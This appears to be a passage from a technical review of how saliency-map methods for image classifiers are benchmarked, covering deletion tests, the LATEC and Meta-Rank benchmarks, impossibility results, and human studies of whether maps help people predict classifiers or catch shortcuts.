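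Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little information. Second, gradient times input and Deep SHAP give negative scores to evidence against the class, so a test that starts with the lowest scores removes that evidence first. This should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, where the probability could barely rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, both methods did better than random deletion.

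A positive correlation between two measures can mean that they disagree. For Deep SHAP, the results of two deletion tests, one removing the most relevant pixels first and the other the least relevant, had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high value is good on the first test and bad on the second, so maps that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Some images probably lose their class easily whichever pixels are removed.

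Gevaert and colleagues also found mostly low correlations between measures, using far more methods and datasets. The exception was a strong negative correlation between the two removal orders, and the paper suggests running only one of them to save time. But these correlations are again computed within each method and then averaged, so they don't show whether two measures rank the methods alike. Suppose method A scores 8, 6 and 4 on three images by one measure and 5, 4 and 3 by another, while method B scores 7, 5 and 3 by the first and 6, 5 and 4 by the second. The two measures are perfectly correlated within each method, yet A scores higher than B on every image by the first measure and lower on every image by the second. Given the reversal on CIFAR-10, running both removal orders seems safer.

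### Seventeen methods and twenty measures

LATEC, the benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, has 20 measures, of which 11 concern faithfulness. For ordinary images it uses ImageNet, satellite photos and retinal scans, each with a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet (another convolutional network) and a vision transformer called DeiT. These are some of the ranks out of 17, after averaging over the datasets and networks:

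| Method | Average over 11 measures | Best and worst | Deletion | Superpixel deletion | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 4.8 | 1 and 12 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Gradient SHAP | 5.9 | 1 and 11 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 3 and 15 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 1 and 13 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 2 and 14 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
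| Guided Backpropagation | 7.6 | 1 and 17 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 3 and 12 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 6 and 15 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 8 and 17 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 17 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 9 and 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 16 |

Someone using only the deletion score would recommend integrated gradients, but it ranks 12th on ROAD. For the 14 methods applicable to the ResNet-50, the standard deviation of a method's rank across the faithfulness measures averaged 3.35. Random ranks would give about 4, so the measures agreed only a little more than they would by chance.

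Averaging over 11 measures reduces the influence of any one of them, but the average depends on how many similar measures it contains. LATEC includes three measures that add or remove pixels step by step and tend to rank methods alike. ROAD, whose ranks correlate negatively with theirs, counts only once. A benchmark with three versions of ROAD and one deletion test would produce a different average from the same maps.

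LATEC recommends Gradient SHAP as a first choice because it ranks high on both faithfulness and stability. This fits the eight-dataset study, where Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP were in the stronger fine-grained group, and the test on bird photos with planted marks, where Gradient SHAP did best. Deep SHAP ranks above DeepLIFT on average in LATEC, as it did on ImageNet for Gevaert and colleagues. But LATEC has no random or edge-filter control, so a high rank only means that a method did better than the others in the benchmark.

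Unlike the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, which VarGrad passed easily, LATEC found no substantial gain in faithfulness from VarGrad or SmoothGrad.

What the ranks mean is also somewhat unclear. The text of *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* describes normalising the results for each measure and dataset, but its flow chart shows each combination of method, measure, dataset and network rescaled separately to run from 0 to 1. If the flow chart is correct, a method scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 could look the same as one scoring between 0.1 and 0.2, and the ranks would mostly reflect the shape of each distribution of scores.

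### Does the ranking carry over to another dataset or network?

LATEC concludes that rankings usually carry over between datasets and networks of the same kind. Its average faithfulness ranks by dataset support this for some methods, such as LIME, which came 13th or 14th on all three datasets. But the differences are not minimal for every method. Grad-CAM went from 6th on ImageNet to 10th on satellite photos, and the plain gradient went from 8th on ImageNet to 12th on retinal scans.

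Image size explains most of the apparent contradiction between LATEC and Gevaert and colleagues, who conclude that results vary strongly between datasets. Gevaert and colleagues found fewer differences among their three sets of large photos, and LATEC has no small images in this comparison. A ranking from ImageNet may therefore be a reasonable first guess for other large photos, but a ranking from MNIST is not.

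Duan and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT but not LIME or SHAP. It pairs six convolutional networks with four datasets (ImageNet, Places-365, Food-101 and satellite photos) in 13 combinations and tests each with both removal orders. The rankings from these 26 cases often diverged widely. ROAD had made the two removal orders agree better on CIFAR-10, but it was no more consistent than simple fills across this wider range.

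Averaging probably explains part of the difference from LATEC, which combines 11 measures before comparing datasets. Seven of LATEC's methods have average ranks between 7.1 and 8.0, so small changes can reorder them. LATEC's overall ranking looks more stable because it includes LIME and Kernel SHAP, which stay near the bottom and which Meta-Rank leaves out.

Duan and colleagues found that rankings were very consistent across saved versions of the same network from different points in its training. The ranking may therefore depend more on the network's design and the dataset than on the exact weights. However, versions from one training run share the same random start, so this comparison can't show whether two separately trained networks would produce the same ranking.

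To combine the 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues give each method a value κ, chosen so that the difference between two methods matches the log-odds of one beating the other:

κ_A − κ_B = log[*P* / (1 − *P*)]

Here *P* is the share of cases in which A ranks above B. If A ranks higher in 20 of 26 cases, the difference should be log(20/6), or 1.2. Eight methods give 28 such equations for eight unknowns, so a solution can generally fit them only approximately. If A ranks higher in every case, the log-odds is infinite and needs a special rule. The result also depends on the mix of cases. Ten of the 26 use satellite photos and six use ImageNet, so a method that does well on satellite photos has an advantage.

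### Vision transformers

Meta-Rank leaves out transformers because most of its methods were designed for convolutional networks. LATEC includes one and finds that most methods rank similarly on it. The exceptions are the Grad-CAM family and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both had to be changed to run on a transformer. Grad-CAM's maps would often have been empty, so LATEC uses absolute activations for the transformer, which makes it a different calculation from the Grad-CAM used on convolutional networks.

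Three further methods work only on transformers. They build a map from the attention weights, which control how much each patch of the photo contributes to the others. One of them, which combines attention with relevance propagation, ranked first on three faithfulness measures and 16th or 17th on three others. LATEC treats this as strong disagreement between measures, but the network may be causing some of it. The attention methods have results from the transformer only, while the other methods' results are averaged over three networks, and all three attention methods ranked between 14th and 17th on the three measures where this one ranked low.

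LIME did much better on a transformer than on a ResNet in the patch-removal test of Jain and colleagues, as did Grad-CAM on the artificial birds of Hesse and colleagues. A poor result on a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that a method will fail on a transformer. Good results on convolutional networks also need checking on transformers, especially for DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which can lose completeness there.

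### Settings behind the same name

The benchmark's settings explain LIME's last place in LATEC more simply than a fault in the method does. LATEC gives LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten altered copies per image, compared with LIME's usual 1,000. It also replaces superpixels with a fixed grid of 16 by 16 pixel squares, which divides a photo into 196 parts. Ten copies are too few to determine a slope for each part, and the benchmark's lasso regression will normally give at most ten squares a non-zero score. More copies would take much more computation because many of the measures recompute maps, but the result is weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it. In the worked ImageNet example of Gevaert and colleagues, most measures showed no significant difference between Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM.

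The benchmarks also handle the sign of a derivative differently. If a pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue are −4, 1 and 0, Tomsett and colleagues give it a score of 4, the largest absolute value. Gevaert and colleagues average the three values and get −1. LATEC keeps only positive attributions, so the −4 has no effect. The same pixel could therefore be near the top of one ranking of pixels and near the bottom of another, even though the method is called the gradient in all three benchmarks.

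Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT use a reference of zero throughout LATEC, but zero can represent different colours in different datasets. LATEC's settings list colour normalisation for the satellite photos but not for the retinal scans, so zero is the average colour in the satellite photos and black in the retinal scans. Some measures also fill deleted pixels with black, while others use average or random colours. A method whose reference matches the fill may gain an advantage on that measure alone.

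Some tests resemble the methods they rate. Occlusion, which covers squares of 50 by 50 pixels, ranked third when the test removed whole regions but 16th when the test removed pixels in small steps. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* attributes this difference to the similarity between occlusion and the test that removes regions.

The number of images matters most when methods perform similarly. LATEC uses 50 images for each combination. If two methods are equally good, the share of images on which one beats the other has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 50 images, 3 with 256 and 0.5 with 10,000.

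Studies that test DeepLIFT do not all use the same formula. The version that did best on the digit-erasing test on MNIST used the RevealCancel rule, whereas Gevaert and colleagues report using Rescale. LATEC does not specify a rule, but it builds on the same software library, Captum, so it probably used Rescale too. The DeepLIFT results from these two studies therefore neither confirm nor contradict the original MNIST result. Testing whether RevealCancel's advantage extends to photos would require running both rules on the same ImageNet network, with the same reference and fill.

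## What a good score lets a person infer about the classifier

An explanation method can do well in benchmarks and still leave its users unable to tell from its maps whether brightening a pixel would raise the class score, whether the network relies on a watermark, or whether its prediction is wrong.

### One map, three behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that any complete and linear attribution method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a classifier behaves. The theorem requires a moderately rich class of possible classifiers, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

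A single pixel is enough to show the problem. Suppose its brightness *x* is 0.5 and the reference input is black. Here are three possible classifiers:

| Classifier | Output at black | Output at 0.5 | Score from integrated gradients or SHAP | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| min(3*x*, 1 − *x*) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output falls |
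| min(2*x*, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |

With only one pixel, completeness alone fixes the score at 0.5, regardless of how the classifier behaves between the baseline and the image or just beyond the image. A network can compute any of the three functions with at most one ReLU.

Suppose a user sees the score of 0.5 and has to say whether brightening the pixel would raise the output. If the user says yes with probability *p*, the answer is right with probability *p* for the first classifier and 1 − *p* for the second. These probabilities add up to 1 for any *p*, as they would for someone who never looked at the map.

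The example extends to larger images because integrated gradients and SHAP are linear. If a classifier adds up one function per pixel, both methods give each pixel the score from its own function. Each pixel could then have any of the three behaviours without changing the map.

The map gets a perfect score on a deletion test because blacking out the pixel lowers all three outputs by 0.5, exactly as the map predicts. The test doesn't detect that the map fails to show how a small change to the pixel would affect the outputs.

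The plain gradient does distinguish the three classifiers, with values of 1, −1 and 0. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it lacks completeness. However, the gradient is reliable only for small changes. For the second classifier, extending the slope of −1 back to black predicts an output of 1, but the true output is 0.

The theorem arguably describes a worst case. Nobody trains networks to have identical maps and opposite behaviour, and in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, LIME's maps helped predict which patches mattered to a particular vision transformer. Knowing more about the classifier also helps. For example, if it is linear, dividing a pixel's score by its difference from the reference gives the exact slope. The theorem still means that users need some reason beyond the method's completeness and linearity to think they can answer their question from a map.

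### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues consider tasks such as describing a classifier's local behaviour, identifying spurious features and finding out what a person could change to get a different decision. They advise defining the task concretely and then running the classifier repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. They show that this simple approach can outperform many complicated attribution methods. In the one-pixel example, a single run with a slightly brighter pixel would answer the question.

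Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, test directly for shortcuts, such as a hospital tag that a network has learned to associate with one class. They take images that lack the tag and that the network assigns to other classes, then add the tag. The network's spurious score is the fraction of these images that switch to the tag's class, so 180 out of 200 gives a score of 0.9. They call a network spurious if its score is above 0.85 and normal if it is below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut they test.

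This gives a clear answer about the tag without any map, but the tester has to suspect the tag first. The main argument for using maps is that they might suggest what to test.

Anyone who publishes a map can at least state what it measures. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for this, based on choices such as the reference, the path and the way of altering the input. The map also describes the classifier, not the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables, so a highlighted pixel may have no statistical link to the label.

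### Gradients that can show any picture

Many maps explain a logit, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a logit's gradient can be almost anything. Take a classifier with logits *f*ᵢ(*x*) and add the same function *g*(*x*) to all of them. The new probability of class *i* is

exp(*f*ᵢ + *g*) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ + *g*) = exp(*g*) exp(*f*ᵢ) / [exp(*g*) Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)] = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

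which is the old probability. But the gradient of the logit has changed from ∇*f*ᵢ to ∇*f*ᵢ + ∇*g*. If *g* is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that form a drawing, the drawing appears in every saliency map and no prediction changes.

Suppose the logit for "cat" is *x*₁ and the logit for "dog" is *x*₂. Adding 10*x*₂ to both logits changes the gradient for "cat" from (1, 0) to (1, 10). Integrated gradients changes in the same way for two white pixels and a black reference.

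*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores (2023)* demonstrates this on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits tended to highlight the upper left corner regardless of the class, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

The gradients of ordinary networks usually look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. In this model, exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)) is proportional to how typical the image *x* is of class *i*. In their experiments, training that improved this implicit model also improved the gradient maps, and training that damaged it made the maps worse. If they are right, part of a saliency map describes what is typical of a class rather than how the network tells classes apart.

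The same problem affects deletion tests that measure the fall in a logit, since some of that fall can come from *g*. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead. But probabilities saturate, which is a drawback when computing the map itself. A difference between two logits avoids both problems, because *g* cancels and softmax isn't applied. Subtracting the average over all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues do for DeepLIFT, also removes *g*. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions (2024)*, methods related to Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, and those related to integrated gradients did better with logits.

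### When people agree with the scores

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with a small study of human intuition as well as with their uniqueness theorem. They told online workers short stories and asked them to divide the credit for an outcome:

- Thirty people heard about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. They had to explain a score of 2.
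- Fifty-two people heard about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so they earned $5.

Adding the fever first raises the sickness score by 5, and adding it after the cough lowers the score by 3, so the fever's Shapley value is the average, 1. The cough's is also 1, and the three men's are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee report that the most common human answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

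"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" assumes that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. That is reasonable for a rule simple enough to explain in a story, but nobody understands an ImageNet network that well. When an explanation of a photo's classification matches people's intuition, the match shows that the explanation is plausible to them, not that it is faithful to the network.

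A division of credit that people agree is fair may not predict what happens when something changes. Even in the sickness story, where the fever gets a score of +1, removing the fever would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5, not lower it to 1.

### What studies from 2026 ask people to do

Several recent studies test whether people can read a map rather than whether they understand the classifier. In *MorphoSHAP (2026)*, 43 people looked at heatmaps and partly masked photos from 150 ImageNet classes and tried to identify the object, choosing from four classes or "not sure". The maps came from Grad-CAM and three SHAP variants. Each method revealed the same amount of the photo, so none benefited from showing more. But as with bounding-box scores, a map could score well by tracing the object even if the network relied on the background.

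*Disentangling Hallucinations (2026)* describes a harder task. The study recruited 200 people and used photos with at least two kinds of object. Participants had to work out which target a map was for without seeing the text prompt that produced it. A map that marks everything prominent should fail, because it would look the same for both targets. But a map can still score well by marking the object itself, whatever the model used to find it.

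*SketchXplain (2026)* makes the distinction explicit by asking participants to name the facial expression that each visualisation conveyed, not the one that the AI would predict. The study recruited 466 people, of whom 176 passed the screening, and showed each visualisation for at most a sixth of a second. The paper also treats maps that reveal parts of the photo as an unfair comparison, since viewers can get the answer from the photo.

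Other studies collect people's opinions of the explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps (2026)*, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps from three differently trained networks for each of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. A clean map could get a high rating as easily when the prediction is wrong as when it is right.

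### Predicting what the classifier will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested understanding more directly by asking people to predict a classifier's answers on new images. They recruited 1,150 online participants and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per condition. Each participant completed three rounds with maps from one method. In each round, they saw five images with the classifier's answers and the maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually prominent areas, made without using the classifier.

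The classifiers had to tell huskies from wolves, one family of leaves from another, and kit foxes from red foxes. The husky network had learned to use the background, and the foxes were a pair of ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 often confused. The table shows participants' accuracy over the three sessions relative to the group without maps, so 1 means no benefit:

| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
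|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

By the last session with the huskies, people using Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers correctly, against 62.9% for people without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave significant gains there. For the leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave significant gains. No method helped with the foxes. The choice of condition accounted for about 9% of the variation in accuracy for the huskies (η² = 0.089) and about 4% for the leaves (η² = 0.042).

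Colin and colleagues compared these results with deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful to people. Six methods on three datasets are too few to show that better deletion scores make maps less useful, but the results don't support the common assumption that a better score means a more helpful map.

The maps probably failed on foxes because they show which regions influenced the network's output but not which features of those regions mattered. If the ears are highlighted in both species, the viewer can't tell whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. That fits the explanation, although the three tasks differ in many other ways. The fox result also comes from one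 deliberately difficult pair of classes, so it can't show that maps are useless for ImageNet in general.

### Noticing when the classifier is wrong

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether maps help people catch mistakes. Their 320 lay participants saw a photo, the label chosen by a ResNet-34 and its confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small region that best supports the label. Others saw a map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier, or the three most similar training photos with the same label. These are the average accuracies, with the spread between participants in brackets. The test photos included some with adversarial perturbations:

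| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% (8.3) | 61.7% (11.4) |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% (8.1) | 60.6% (9.3) |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% (6.9) | 56.7% (10.6) |
| Prominent object | 72.1% (7.6) | 61.7% (10.9) |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1% (5.9) | 57.2% (10.6) |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on ImageNet. Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy on dog breeds by five points, or nearly half a standard deviation. People who don't know the breeds can't tell from a map highlighting the dog's head whether the label is right, but the map may make them more willing to accept it.

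The maps look better when only unaltered photos are counted and each kind is weighted by how often it occurs in ImageNet. On that measure, the network alone, accepting its own label when its confidence was high enough, reached 80.8%. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. But the prominent-object map also beat the network alone by at least about six points, so a map can help people judge a label without explaining anything about the network. On unaltered dog photos, people with heatmaps did worse than the network alone.

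Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether three scores based on bounding boxes, including the pointing game, predicted human accuracy. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. They didn't test whether deletion scores predicted human accuracy. The main results also don't cover the plain gradient, integrated gradients or SHAP, which they dropped after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

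Even among machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%, lower than the 76.7% average of the six who used similar photos. With groups that small, a few individuals could easily account for the gap.

### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

In a 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One classifier had learned to rely on backgrounds. With either gradient maps or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both.

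Most participants noticed that the faulty network's maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected a network trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but based that decision overwhelmingly on its predictions. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on maps when they can't judge the labels themselves.

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's predictions. No explanation helped the unwarned group detect the classifier's reliance on a spurious signal. In the warned group, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only for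 concept activation, and only when the signal was visible. Concept activation measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user has defined with examples.

They also directly compared maps from normal and faulty networks, using the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. For images without the planted signal, the maps didn't reliably reveal which network was faulty. The maps could also highlight a planted tag even when the network ignored it. A blurred background was harder to detect than a tag or a pattern of stripes.

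To confirm that a network uses a visible signal, they therefore recommend computing maps for images that contain the signal and for the class that the signal predicts. Someone who browses a random selection of photos may never see that combination of image and class.

### Shortcuts that maps have revealed

Maps have nevertheless exposed real and planted faults. In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photos in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, including a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". At first, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's maps, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Colin and colleagues got a similar result in their husky task, using a different measure and separate control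 groups.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a shortcut that nobody had planted. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain a classifier that was good at recognising horses in a standard photo collection. About a fifth of the horse photos had a tag in the bottom corner naming their source, and the maps highlighted that corner. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photo of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

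The map suggested that the network relied on the tag, and tests on edited photos confirmed it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. It also guards against false alarms, because if the map highlights a tag that the network doesn't use, removing the tag won't change the prediction.

Snow and a source tag are easy to recognise once a map highlights them, but other shortcuts have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used for the X-ray. A scanner can leave slight differences in contrast or noise across the whole image, and a map of that network might highlight the hip and look reasonable.
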